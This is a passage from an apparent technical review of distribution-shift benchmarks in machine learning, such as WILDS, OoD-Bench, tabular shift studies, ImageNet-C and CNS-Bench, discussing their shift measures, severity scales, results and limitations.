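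Models trained on reviews up to 2013 lost at most 1.1 points on later Amazon reviews and 3.1 on later Yelp reviews, compared with models trained on the later years. Changing the product category caused a modest loss or none for most categories, but accuracy on clothing was 75.2% for a model trained on four other categories and 83.0% for one trained on clothing.

In two other cases, performance did drop, but the shift caused only part of the loss or none of it. In one, a model used records of police stops in New York to predict whether a pedestrian carried a weapon. When the model was set to find 60% of the weapons, 13.5% of the Black pedestrians it flagged had one, compared with 36.2% of the white pedestrians it flagged. Training only on stops of Black pedestrians did not improve the figure for that group, which was 13.1%. Koh and colleagues conclude that the disparity comes from noisier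 data, perhaps because of biased policing, rather than from a shift between groups.

The other case was a dataset of where certain proteins bind to DNA in different types of cell. For a protein called MAX, average precision fell from 68.3 on the training cell types to 45.0 on liver, an apparent gap of 23.3. A model trained on liver reached only 57.6, which reduces the gap to 12.6. Koh and colleagues left the dataset out even though this gap was still sizeable, because liver was the only natural tissue among laboratory cell lines, and because the models for a second protein could not fit all the cell types at once even without a shift.

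Requiring a performance gap makes sense because WILDS exists to help people develop better training methods, and a dataset with no gap leaves nothing to improve. The other two criteria were realism and solvability. Koh and colleagues consider it unrealistic to train a pedestrian detector only on daytime photographs and test it at night, because anyone building such a detector would collect both day and night photographs. No model can cope with every conceivable change, so each dataset includes several training domains from which a method might learn what varies.

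WILDS therefore defines shift, in effect, by the harm it did to standard models of 2020 and 2021. The ten gaps can't be used to estimate how often a new year or a new place does harm, because WILDS excluded the harmless cases. This selection also makes WILDS a poor test of the distances in the previous section. A good measure of shift should be small for harmless changes and large for harmful ones, and testing it only on harmful changes can't reveal whether it raises false alarms. Adding BDD100K and the review datasets would help to check for them.

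How much a shift harms accuracy also depends on how much effort goes into the model. RxRx1 began as a public competition, and its best entrants reached nearly perfect accuracy on the same test batches where the ERM model in WILDS scored 29.9%. They used larger images with more colour channels, bigger networks and predictions pooled from two images of each sample. They also had labels for some control samples in the test batches and exploited regularities in the layout of the experiment, which WILDS discourages. The comparison is therefore loose, but it shows that the 9.9-point gap depends on the model and the rules as well as the batch effect.

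### What one domain label leaves unrecorded

The label "hospital" in Camelyon17 covers everything that differs between two hospitals, including the stain, the scanner and the patients, who may be older or sicker in one hospital or have different subtypes of cancer. Even within a hospital, differences in technician and scanner can affect a model. Earlier work suggests that stain is the main difference in such data, and special methods for varying the colours of training images have closed the performance gap on a related dataset. But the domain label identifies only the hospital, so we can't tell from it whether a hospital is unusual in its stain or in its patients.

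Each hospital contributes only ten slides, and the tens of thousands of patches cut from them are not independent samples of the hospital. Some of the apparent difference between hospitals may therefore be variation between individual slides.

GlobalWheat's richer records, which include the date, site, sensor and growth stage for nearly every session, help a little. Four sessions at one site in Kansas differ mainly in growth stage, and the model's accuracy is similar on all four, so Koh and colleagues doubt that growth stage explains much. The other attributes tend to change together, so no comparison within the dataset can completely separate their effects. For example, most of the French training images come from handheld cameras, while the Kansas images come from a tractor, in another climate and with other varieties of wheat.

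Cameras in iWildCam differ in angle, lighting, vegetation and background, and also in the animals that live nearby. New cameras therefore bring both a covariate shift and a label shift. The number of photographs per camera ranges from 1 to 8,494, with a median of 194.

In CivilComments, the identity labels record whom a comment mentions, not who wrote it. Comments that mention several identities are too rare for a reliable score. Koh and colleagues merged smaller groups to make them large enough to measure, so Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist and atheist identities all fall under "other religions". If a model did badly on only one of these identities, its score on the merged group would drop by less.

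Later researchers have analyzed these shifts in more detail than the domain labels provide. *OoD Bench* measures whether Camelyon17's shift consists of new features or broken correlations, and the OODSelect method searches WILDS data for subsets where models fail in ways that average results don't show.

### Unlabelled data and ordered time

*Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh et al., 2022) added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten datasets, all except RxRx1 and Py150. Such data are often easy to get, since hospitals accumulate slides that no pathologist has annotated and most wildlife cameras produce photographs that nobody has labelled. The update added images from 3,215 more cameras to iWildCam.

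The WILDS 2.0 update blurs the line between the categories further. In Camelyon17, a method may now train on unlabelled patches from the test hospital. The labelled training data still includes nothing from that hospital, so the task remains domain generalization by the original definition, but the hospital's stain and scanner are no longer new to a model trained on those patches.

Many of the methods that Sagawa and colleagues tested for using the extra unlabelled data did no better than ordinary training on the labelled data, and the only clear successes were on Camelyon17 and FMoW. The successful methods relied heavily on altered copies of the training images, a technique much less developed for text and molecules. Further pretraining of language models on unlabelled text did not help, although it had in earlier work. The image methods had previously done well on shifts such as photographs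 to sketches, so the result supports the original complaint that success on one kind of shift may not carry over to another.

Time is the one attribute in WILDS with a natural order. Hospital 5 is no further from hospital 1 than hospital 2 is, but 2017 is further from 2013 than 2014 is. FMoW's results follow that order. Average accuracy was 1.7 points below the baseline for images from 2013 to 2016 and 6.7 points below for those from 2016 to 2018. For the last year alone, 2017, it was 11.6 points below. (Here too, the first figure is a little flattering, because Koh and colleagues used those images to choose the model's settings.)

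Wild-Time, a later benchmark, builds on this idea by ordering data by timestamp. A researcher can then see how performance changes as the test data move further from the training period, instead of getting one number for "the future". But the number of years elapsed measures shift only to the extent that the data change steadily. A year in which a city builds a new airport may change its satellite images more than the previous five years did, and for the Amazon reviews several years made almost no difference.

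### Comparing scores over the years

By July 2021, according to the Stanford AI Lab, researchers had used WILDS to study training methods, how well models estimate their own uncertainty, and when models should decline to answer. At the time, a method called Fish, which favours training steps that help several domains at once, led the public leaderboard on several datasets. Jeon and colleagues still took their examples of shift from WILDS in 2025.

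The 2022 update left the labelled data and the scoring unchanged, so earlier results remain directly comparable with later ones, according to the WILDS home page. The models, however, may have very different advantages. The main leaderboard is for methods that use the standard model designs and no outside data, and a separate one takes entries with other designs or additional pretraining. Higher scores on the main leaderboard suggest a better training method, but on the separate one they may mean that the model was already trained on similar images elsewhere.

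Camelyon17 also has two tracks. In one, entrants must train their models from scratch and may not use techniques designed for colour. The other has neither restriction, so a high score there may show only that a model handles differences in staining, which would be of little help in a hospital where the patients differ instead.

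## OoD-Bench: placing existing benchmarks on two axes

Slides from a new hospital may contain colours that never appeared in training, or familiar colours that no longer go with the same diagnoses. In *OoD-Bench*, Nanyang Ye, Kaican Li and colleagues measure these two kinds of change separately, so every shift gets two scores. Diversity shift comes from feature values that occur in only one of the training and test distributions, while correlation shift comes from values that occur in both but whose link to the label has changed.

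### The two formulas

Ye and colleagues divide the hidden features of an input into two groups. Features in the group Z₁ determine the label, as an animal's shape determines whether we call it a cow. Features in Z₂, such as the ground the animal stands on, do not, and only these enter the formulas. Let p(z) be the probability of a feature value z in the training distribution and q(z) its probability in the test distribution. Let p(y|z) and q(y|z) be the probabilities of a label y among examples with that value. The set S contains the values of Z₂ that have zero probability in one of the distributions, and the set T contains the values that occur in both. Then

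D_div = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

D_cor = ½ ∫_T √(p(z) q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz

Both quantities run from 0 to 1. The square root gives little weight to features that are rare in either distribution. If a feature has only a few possible values, the integrals become sums.

Suppose a classifier has to tell cows from camels, and the ground is the only feature in Z₂. The table gives the share of photographs of each kind.

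| Ground | Cow, training | Camel, training | Cow, test | Camel, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Sand | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Snow | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Snow is the only value in S, so the diversity shift is ½ × 0.40, or 0.20. On grass, the share of cows falls from 0.80 to 0.50 and the share of camels rises from 0.20 to 0.50, so the sum over labels is 0.60. The sum for sand is also 0.60. Grass and sand each have a probability of 0.50 in training and 0.30 in the test data, and the square root of the product of these probabilities is 0.387. The correlation shift is therefore ½ × (0.387 × 0.60 + 0.387 × 0.60), or 0.23.

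Neither number changes when a shared feature becomes more or less common, as long as its link to the label stays the same. This is a serious omission. Shifts A and B, the invented shifts between day and night photographs, only changed the proportions of familiar scenes. If the mix of animals within each kind of scene stayed the same, both shifts would score zero on both axes, even though shift B lowered the classifier's accuracy by 18 points. Olivia Wiles and colleagues, whose work Ye and colleagues cite as concurrent, cover some of these cases with a third category, low-data drift, which applies when the training data contain too few examples of something common in the test data.

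### Estimating them with a network

Photographs aren't labeled with their hidden features, so Ye and colleagues train a network to find some. Like the classifier behind the proxy A-distance, the network predicts which distribution an example comes from. One part turns the image into eight numbers, and another combines these with the example's label to make the prediction. The label matters because a feature may be equally common in both distributions but occur with different labels. If grass were equally common in both, for example, its presence alone wouldn't help identify the distribution, but its presence in an image labeled "camel" might.

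Each training batch contains the same number of examples from each distribution and, on average, the same number with each label. This removes label shift from the measurement.

Ye and colleagues next estimate how densely each distribution covers the space of eight numbers. They use kernel density estimation, which places a small bell-shaped bump on every example and adds up the bumps. They then draw 10,000 random points from the combined density. A point counts towards diversity shift if either distribution has a density below 10⁻¹² there, and towards correlation shift if both have a density above 5 × 10⁻⁴. Points between these thresholds count towards neither, so the method can miss features that are very rare, but not absent, in training.

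The method does well on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green. Colour predicts the label in training, but the link reverses in the test data. When Ye and colleagues weakened the reversal in steps, the estimated correlation shift fell from 0.67 to 0.48, 0.34, 0.18 and 0.00. If their settings are the probabilities that a colour goes with a label, the formula gives 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 for colour alone, so the estimates are somewhat low but in the right order. Diversity shift stayed at zero during these steps, but rose to 0.93 when they made the test digits blue. As the correlation changed, Wasserstein distance fell only from 0.08 to 0.06, and MMD from 0.01 to 0.00.

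Correlation shift is harder to estimate for photographs. For NICO, a collection of animals and vehicles against different backgrounds, Ye and colleagues chose the images so that vehicles dominate the snow and beach scenes in training and animals dominate them in the test data. Applying the formula to their image counts gives a correlation shift of about 0.86, but their estimate is 0.24. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the network also has to tell two training sets apart, but the difference is large. One possible reason is that the eight numbers also capture the animal or vehicle itself. The label would then follow from them in both distributions, and the estimate would not reflect the changed link between label and background.

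### Where the benchmarks fall

The table shows the estimates, with standard errors over five runs where these are at least 0.01.

| Dataset | Main change from training to test | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Style, such as photographs to sketches | 0.81 ± 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Office-Home | Style, such as product pictures to clip art | 0.17 ± 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Terra Incognita | Location of a wildlife camera | 0.92 ± 0.06 | 0.00 |
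| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 1.07 ± 0.80 | 0.00 |
| DomainNet | Style | 0.43 ± 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Colored MNIST | Link between colour and digit | 0.00 | 0.55 ± 0.13 |
| CelebA | Link between gender and hair colour | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.29 ± 0.04 |
| NICO | Link between background and object | 0.11 ± 0.06 | 0.24 ± 0.08 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that models had misclassified | 0.02 | 0.06 ± 0.05 |
| ImageNet-R | Photographs to paintings, cartoons and so on | 0.06 ± 0.01 | 0.21 ± 0.01 |
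| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs, collected in the same way | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.49 ± 0.10 |

Most of the datasets lie on or near one of the axes. Some of this clustering follows from the definitions. Features in S count only towards diversity shift and features in T only towards correlation shift, and under the formulas the two numbers can't add up to more than 1. Terra Incognita has a diversity shift of 0.92, so its correlation shift can be at most 0.08. The limit doesn't explain why Office-Home and CelebA lie near an axis, since their totals are far below 1. But people who build benchmarks usually set out to change either the look of the images or a correlation. The CelebA images, for example, were selected so that nearly all the blond people are women in the training data and half are men in the test data.

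Camelyon17's estimated diversity shift of 1.07 exceeds the theoretical maximum of 1, which can happen because the estimate uses random points and approximate densities. The error of 0.80 is a more serious problem, because it means Camelyon17 could have a smaller diversity shift than DomainNet or a larger one than Terra Incognita. The correlation shift is much more certain, at zero to two decimal places. The estimates therefore suggest that a new hospital brings new features rather than changed correlations, but they don't show whether those features come from the stain, the scanner or the patients.

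The estimates for the ImageNet variants are puzzling. ImageNet-R replaces photographs with artworks and cartoons, much as PACS does, yet its estimated diversity shift is only 0.06. ImageNet-V2 was meant to replicate how the original test images were collected, yet its estimated correlation shift is nearly as large as that of Colored MNIST. Ye and colleagues say this partly explains why models lose accuracy on ImageNet-V2. That may be right, but ImageNet-V2 has only ten images per class, and the method needs a separate density for each class. Random errors in those densities would tend to raise the estimate, because the formula adds up absolute differences, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel.

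The estimates also vary with the network. For Colored MNIST, the average correlation shift was 0.64 with ResNet-18 and 0.90 with a small EfficientNet after its longest training. For PACS, estimates of diversity shift ranged from 0.56 to 0.97 with ResNet-18 and from 0.58 to 2.68 with a larger EfficientNet. Ye and colleagues found no significant difference among the networks that they compared statistically on Colored MNIST, and they prove that the features converge to a fixed solution as a network becomes infinitely wide. In all their tests, changing the network never changed which axis dominated. The method is therefore fairly reliable for identifying a dataset's main kind of shift, but small differences between estimates, such as 0.8 versus 0.9, mean little.

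The shift estimates also don't measure difficulty, as Ye and colleagues warn. An ERM model scored 94.7% on Camelyon17 and 42.6% on Terra Incognita, although both have a large estimated diversity shift.

### Training methods on each axis

Ye and colleagues see the two numbers mainly as a way to choose a training method. Their experiments build on DomainBed, a test suite from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). Researchers had tested the many published methods for domain generalization with different networks and different ways of choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used DomainBed to test nine methods, including ERM, with the same procedure on seven image datasets. They held out one domain at a time, trained on the others, tried 20 random settings per method, and repeated everything three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

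With a modern network and randomly altered copies of the training images, ERM beat the best published results on several datasets. Its average accuracy was 85.7% on PACS and 67.5% on Office-Home, compared with 84.5% and 65.5% for the best earlier results. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argue that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings, since someone facing a new domain has no test examples to guide the choice.

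Colored MNIST was the only one of the seven datasets with a link to the label that changed between domains. Ye and colleagues suspected that this mix hid the strengths of some methods. They ran ERM and 15 other methods on four datasets with mainly diversity shift (PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and Camelyon17) and three with mainly correlation shift. On each dataset, a method gained a point if it beat ERM by more than ERM's standard error and lost a point if it fell short by more than that. These are the results for ERM and six of the others:

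| Method | Score, diversity | Average accuracy, diversity | Score, correlation | Colored MNIST | CelebA | NICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSC | +2 | 71.1 | −1 | 28.6 | 85.9 | 74.3 |
| MMD | +2 | 69.7 | −1 | 50.7 | 86.0 | 68.9 |
| SagNet | +1 | 70.4 | −2 | 30.5 | 85.8 | 69.8 |
| ERM | 0 | 70.5 | 0 | 29.9 | 87.2 | 72.1 |
| IRM | −1 | 70.3 | 0 | 60.2 | 85.4 | 73.3 |
| VREx | −1 | 70.0 | +1 | 56.3 | 87.3 | 71.5 |
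| Group DRO | −1 | 68.9 | +1 | 32.5 | 87.5 | 71.0 |

None of the 15 methods scored above ERM on both diversity shift and correlation shift. RSC, MMD (here a training method) and SagNet scored above ERM on diversity shift and below it on correlation shift. RSC suppresses the features a network relies on most, MMD makes the features of different domains alike, and SagNet reduces the network's reliance on style. VREx, which is designed to equalize the loss across training domains, and Group DRO scored above ERM on correlation shift and below it on diversity shift.

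The scores exaggerate the pattern, however. MMD has a score of +2 on diversity shift but a lower average accuracy than ERM, because it beat ERM by half a point or less on three datasets and lost by 4.3 points on Terra Incognita. The +1 that VREx and Group DRO each have on correlation shift comes entirely from Colored MNIST. Ye and colleagues chose the settings for Colored MNIST and CelebA using data from the test domain, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't accept as a valid way to compare methods. IRM doubled ERM's accuracy on Colored MNIST, but it did worse than ERM on CelebA and about the same on NICO.

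A small extra experiment supports the idea that each method suits one kind of shift. On ImageNet-V2, where the estimates indicate mainly correlation shift, ERM scored 32.4% and RSC 28.3%. Still, the evidence for this idea is much weaker than the evidence that no method reliably beats ERM.

### Changes in P(x) and changes in P(y|x)

Statisticians more often divide shifts into changes in P(x) and changes in P(y|x), where x is the whole input. Correlation shift is not a change in P(y|x), because Ye and colleagues assume that the same rule assigns labels everywhere. A camel on grass is still labeled a camel, even if the link between grass and cows has weakened. This assumption is reasonable for photographs, which usually show everything the label depends on. It is much less reasonable for tabular data, such as records of age and occupation, because the table may omit an important variable.

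Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, studied such data, mostly from the US census. One task was to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. A classifier trained on data from California was 10.3 points less accurate in Puerto Rico, where people with the same education and occupation have different incomes. Liu and colleagues separated the drop in accuracy into a part due to the change in inputs and a part due to the change in P(y|x). They did this by comparing both places on a common mix of inputs, so that any remaining difference in error must come from P(y|x). The change in P(y|x) accounted for 89% of the drop.

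They found the same in most of their data. Among 169 pairs of training and test populations where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, changes in P(y|x) accounted for over half the fall in 87.2% of pairs. Because these pairs all had large losses, the figure doesn't show how common such changes are among shifts in general. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a version of the paper last revised in August 2025, is a larger study of eight datasets and 45 methods. In it, changes in P(y|x) are again the most common kind of shift, and methods designed for robustness do no better than ordinary ones.

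The kind of shift also affects how well in-distribution scores can guide the choice of a model. When models were tested on a shift from California to Puerto Rico, their accuracy in California explained only 19% of the variation in their accuracy in Puerto Rico. Liu and colleagues then made an artificial shift from younger to older Californians, in which the drop in accuracy came entirely from the change in P(x). In that case, in-distribution accuracy explained 84% of the variation.

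When P(y|x) is known to have changed, one possible remedy is to collect some labels from the new place. In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a language model to turn each row of census data into features, trained a small network on these features in one US state, and adapted it to another state with 32 labelled examples. Adaptation improved performance at predicting public health insurance by an average of 1.2 points over all 2,550 pairs of states, and by 5.4 points over the 500 worst pairs. The gain was larger where P(y|x) changed more.

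A second tabular benchmark seems at first to suggest a different conclusion. In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) assembled 15 binary classification tasks and measured three kinds of shift in each. Label shift correlated with the performance gap at about 0.7, while their measures of change in P(x) and P(y|x) showed no clear relation to it.

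One task, predicting whether a child has a high blood lead level, shows how label shift alone can produce a gap. The out-of-distribution test data come from a group with a different poverty level. All 12 models scored 97.1% in-distribution and 92.0% out-of-distribution, as we would expect if they predicted "not high" for every child. The 5.1-point gap also equals the change in the share of children with high levels.

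The lack of a relation with P(y|x) is weak evidence because the measure for P(y|x) is poor. Gardner and colleagues trained a network on the original population and compared the features it computed for inputs from the two populations. The comparison uses no labels from the new population, so it can't detect a change in the labels of the same inputs. Its values correlate at 0.99 with those of the measure for P(x), but almost entirely because of two intensive-care tasks with values in the tens of billions. Gardner and colleagues present all three measures as approximations.

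The two tabular studies may have detected the same shift. If the same jobs pay less in Puerto Rico, fewer people there earn over $50,000. Liu and colleagues would count this as a change in P(y|x), while the measure in TableShift would count it as label shift.

These results point to a limitation of the two axes in *OoD-Bench*. *OoD-Bench* balances the labels before measuring, which removes label shift, and assumes that P(y|x) never changes. A tabular dataset could therefore have a large performance gap caused by label shift or a change in P(y|x) and still lie near zero on both axes. *NICO++* (2023), a later image benchmark, uses different axes, covariate shift and concept shift. It places PACS, Office-Home and two WILDS datasets on them, and reports that its own images have the most covariate shift and the least concept shift of the datasets compared.

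### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Ye and colleagues left open whether any method could do well on both of their axes. *Bayesian Cross-Modal Alignment Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) presents one that does. The method starts from a large model pretrained on images and text, and it beats all the earlier methods by around 10% on PACS and more than 20% on NICO. The NICO comparison is uneven, though. Ye and colleagues deliberately avoided pretraining there because NICO's animals and vehicles overlap heavily with the classes in ImageNet, the usual source of pretraining images. On a second dataset with strong spurious correlations, the new method also beat others that use similar pretrained models, so pretraining probably doesn't account for all of the gain.

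An extended version of the benchmark, OoDBench+, appeared in March 2026. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) applied the benchmark's idea of diversity shift to tabular data. They searched each dataset for a compact region that a simple model could no longer predict once the region was left out of the training data. They used this loss of performance as a proxy for the size of the shift and did not estimate D_div. The choice of simple model affected which datasets they could make difficult in this way. For 12 of the 40 datasets, the two models in the final comparison still predicted the missing region reasonably well. They left correlation shift for later work, partly because it is hard to separate real from spurious relationships in a table.

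## ImageNet-C and CNS-Bench: raising the severity of one factor step by step

Ye and colleagues had to estimate the size of each shift after other people had collected the data. Researchers who create a shift themselves can set its size in advance. They can add a little snow to a photograph, then more, and record a classifier's accuracy at each setting, which is called the severity. This approach treats shift as a matter of degree from the start, but a given severity level is surprisingly hard to interpret.

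### ImageNet-C and its error score

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, and for years it was the standard test for image classifiers. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, turned its 50,000 validation images into a robustness test called ImageNet-C. They wrote programs that apply 15 types of corruption in four groups: noise, blur, weather, and digital effects such as JPEG compression. Each type has five levels of severity, so every photograph has 75 corrupted copies. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage researchers from training on these corruptions.

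To summarize the results, they compare each classifier with AlexNet, a network from 2012. If E(f, c, s) is the error rate of classifier f on corruption c at severity s, the corruption error is

CE(f, c) = Σ_s E(f, c, s) / Σ_s E(AlexNet, c, s)

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over the 15 types, as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by AlexNet's errors because some corruptions are harder than others. For example, fog often hides an object more than a change in brightness does.

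A second score, the relative mCE, subtracts the error on clean images from every term in both sums. It is a form of performance gap, with clean images as the ID baseline. The two scores can rank networks differently. ResNet-50 had a clean error of 23.9%, against AlexNet's 43.5%, and an mCE of 76.7. But its relative mCE was 105.0, so corruption raised its error slightly more than it raised AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed between the two.

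Hendrycks and Dietterich also write that any baseline would do in place of AlexNet, even one that is always wrong. But the choice can decide which classifier wins. Suppose there are only two corruptions, and AlexNet's error is 40% on brightness and 80% on fog. Classifier A has errors of 20% and 60%, and classifier B has errors of 26% and 50%. With AlexNet as the baseline, A wins with an mCE of 62.5 to B's 63.8. With a baseline that is always wrong, B wins with 38 to A's 40.

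Classifiers have improved greatly since 2019. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that its model, pretrained without labels, was the most robust on ImageNet-C of those compared. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that ImageNet-C is becoming less useful as a test because training sets collected from the web already contain blurred and compressed pictures. Level 3 blur may therefore be a shift for a model trained on ImageNet but hardly one for a model trained on web data.

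### Level 3 snow and level 3 blur

The five levels of each corruption come from program settings, such as the width of a blur or the amount of noise, that have no common unit. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each level changes a picture, using 5,000 everyday photographs from the COCO dataset. One of its measures, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), falls as the corrupted pixels differ more from the originals. A fall of 10 decibels means ten times the squared error.

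| PSNR in decibels | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 24.6 | 23.6 | 22.2 | 21.4 | 20.7 |
| Fog | 13.9 | 12.9 | 12.3 | 12.2 | 11.8 |
| Snow | 15.3 | 11.3 | 11.2 | 9.6 | 8.5 |
| Elastic transform | 14.4 | 12.8 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 18.2 |

At level 3, snow has about 13 times the squared error of defocus blur, and even the lightest snow changes the pixels more than the heaviest blur. The steps between levels are also uneven. Snow gets much heavier from level 1 to level 2, then hardly changes from level 2 to level 3. The elastic transform, which stretches small regions of the picture, is milder at level 3 than at level 1 on all three measures Becker and colleagues used.

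PSNR can't serve as the missing unit, though, because other measures rank the corruptions differently. LPIPS compares the features that a neural network computes from two pictures, and is meant to be closer to human perception. Level 3 fog is a much stronger corruption than level 3 defocus blur by PSNR, but a weaker one by LPIPS, at 0.31 against 0.43. Becker and colleagues present their measures as descriptions of the pictures and don't claim that the measures predict difficulty.

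The same level can also affect two photographs differently. Brightening a picture that is already bright makes the object harder to see, but brightening a dark one by the same amount may make it easier. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) give this example in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*. They define severity by the result instead of the setting, on a scale from 0 (an unchanged picture) to 1 (all visual information gone). They draw settings at random, measure where each corrupted picture falls on the scale, and average a classifier's accuracy evenly over the whole range. ImageNet-C's five settings cover little of this range, so its scores may miss weaknesses between and beyond them. The method works only for corruptions that don't move parts of the picture, so it excludes rotation and stretching.

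*LAION-C* takes a third approach and sets its levels by difficulty, from nearly perfect accuracy down to chance, for either human volunteers or one particular network. This makes the top levels of different distortions comparable, at least for that observer. But a different observer could need different levels, a weakness shared by any measure based on loss of performance.

An image's label may stop being valid at the highest severity. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that edit a model's image representations, leaves out ImageNet-C's level 5 because the corruption often hides the object. When nobody can see the object, it is hard to count a wrong prediction against the classifier.

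### How CNS-Bench makes its images

ImageNet-C adds snow as an effect on top of a finished photograph. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) uses an image generator to put the snow into the scene, where it can settle on the ground and on the animal. Earlier benchmarks also used generators, but only to make pictures with or without snow. CNS-Bench makes the amount of snow adjustable, in three steps.

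The first step is to make the generated pictures resemble ImageNet. The generator, Stable Diffusion 2.0, starts from random noise and gradually removes it to produce a picture that fits a text prompt. Its pictures differ from ImageNet's, and a ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet classified only 68% of them correctly even without any shift. Dünkel and colleagues therefore added a new "word" for each class and adjusted its numerical representation until it worked best for removing noise from ImageNet photographs of that class. The classifier's accuracy rose to 74%. The FID, a distance between the features of two sets of images, fell from 33.8 to 27.1, so the generated pictures were closer to ImageNet but still distinguishable from it.

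The second step builds the dial. A LoRA adapter is a compact set of changes to a large model's weights. Dünkel and colleagues trained one for each combination of class and shift, for example to turn "red fox" into "red fox in heavy snow". If θ stands for the generator's weights and θ_LoRA for the adapter, the generator runs with

θ* = θ + s θ_LoRA

Setting s = 0 adds no snow, and a larger s should add more. The starting noise is the same at every setting, and the adapter stays off for the first quarter of the process, when the layout of the picture takes shape. The pictures therefore show roughly the same fox in the same place, with more snow as s increases.

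The third step is a filter. At high settings the fox may disappear or turn into something else, and a classifier is then right not to answer "fox". Two checks use CLIP, a model trained on captioned web images to represent images and texts in the same space, to measure how well the picture fits the texts "a picture of a fox" and "a picture of a fox in snow". Two others compare the picture with the one at s = 0, using features from CLIP and from a model called DINOv2. The filter removes any picture that fails at least two of the four checks.

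On hand-labelled pictures, the filter caught 88% of those that no longer showed the class (the true positive rate) and wrongly removed 12% of those that did (the false positive rate). An older method, which checks only how well the picture matches the text, caught 90% but wrongly removed 36%. Wrong removals tend to exclude the hard pictures, which makes every classifier look more robust than it is. When people checked 300 pictures from the finished benchmark, they found three that did not show the class.

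The benchmark has 14 shifts. Eight are styles, such as cartoon, painting and tattoo, and six are weather or dirty air, such as snow, fog and sandstorm. It covers 100 ImageNet classes at five levels of s, from 0.5 to 2.5, plus the unshifted images at s = 0. Training the required 1,400 adapters took about 2,000 GPU hours.

Filtering also changes what the severity scale measures. Dünkel and colleagues generated 420,000 pictures and kept 192,168, or 32,028 at each setting. They evaluated a series only if its pictures passed the filter at every setting, which removed more than half of the series. In the remaining series, the object stayed recognizable even at the highest setting. CNS-Bench therefore measures the effect of heavier snow only where the snow never hides the object, which is a milder test than real winter weather.

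### Failure points and changing ranks

A dial makes it possible to ask when a classifier first goes wrong. For a picture X(s) of class c and a classifier f, the failure point is the smallest scale at which the classifier errs:

failure point = min { s : f(X(s)) ≠ c }

If a classifier recognizes the fox at every setting up to 1.5 and calls it a wolf at 2, its failure point is 2, even if the classifier is right again at 2.5. The precision of the failure point is limited by the size of the steps between settings. Counting the failure points at each setting shows whether a shift causes errors gradually or suddenly.

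Failures accumulate gradually for snow, but many occur together at about s = 1.5 for the cartoon style. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that classifiers may switch to "comic book", which is itself an ImageNet class. If so, the classifier's answer is arguably reasonable, since both labels fit the image, and the failure point reflects ImageNet's list of classes as much as the classifier's robustness.

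They tested more than 40 classifiers. The table shows the accuracy of three of them, averaged over all 14 shifts.

| Accuracy (%) | s = 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 93 | 93 | 92 | 89 | 85 | 79 | 89 |
| DeiT3-H | 92 | 92 | 91 | 89 | 86 | 81 | 89 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 87 | 88 | 88 | 87 | 86 | 81 | 86 |

ConvNeXt-B starts six points ahead of CLIP, still leads by two at s = 1.5, and is two points behind at s = 2.5. ConvNeXt-B is therefore the better choice for light snow and CLIP for a blizzard, but the averages would mislead someone choosing a classifier for a blizzard. The two metrics taken from ImageNet-C also rank the models differently. ConvNeXt-B has the lower mean corruption error, at 0.36 against 0.42, while CLIP has a much lower relative corruption error, at 0.23 against 0.69.

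The comparison may favor CLIP, because CLIP was also used to filter the benchmark's pictures. ConvNeXt-B leads CLIP by 16 points on real ImageNet photographs across all 1,000 classes, but by six on the unshifted generated pictures. The choice of 100 classes could explain some of that difference, but the filter probably does too. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between ConvNeXt-B and DeiT3-H, since neither is a CLIP model, and their ranking also reverses. But the differences between them are small, and DeiT3-H has seven times as many parameters.

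Whether models change rank also depends on the type of shift. With the painting style, a standard vision transformer did better than its rivals at low settings and worse at high ones, while the order of the models stayed the same for the cartoon style. Dünkel and colleagues treat two models as tied if their one-standard-error ranges overlap. This is a lenient test for deciding that two models differ, so some of the smaller rank changes may be due to chance. They found similar changes on ImageNet-C when they varied contrast over seven levels, so the effect doesn't come only from generated pictures.

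### What one step of the dial amounts to

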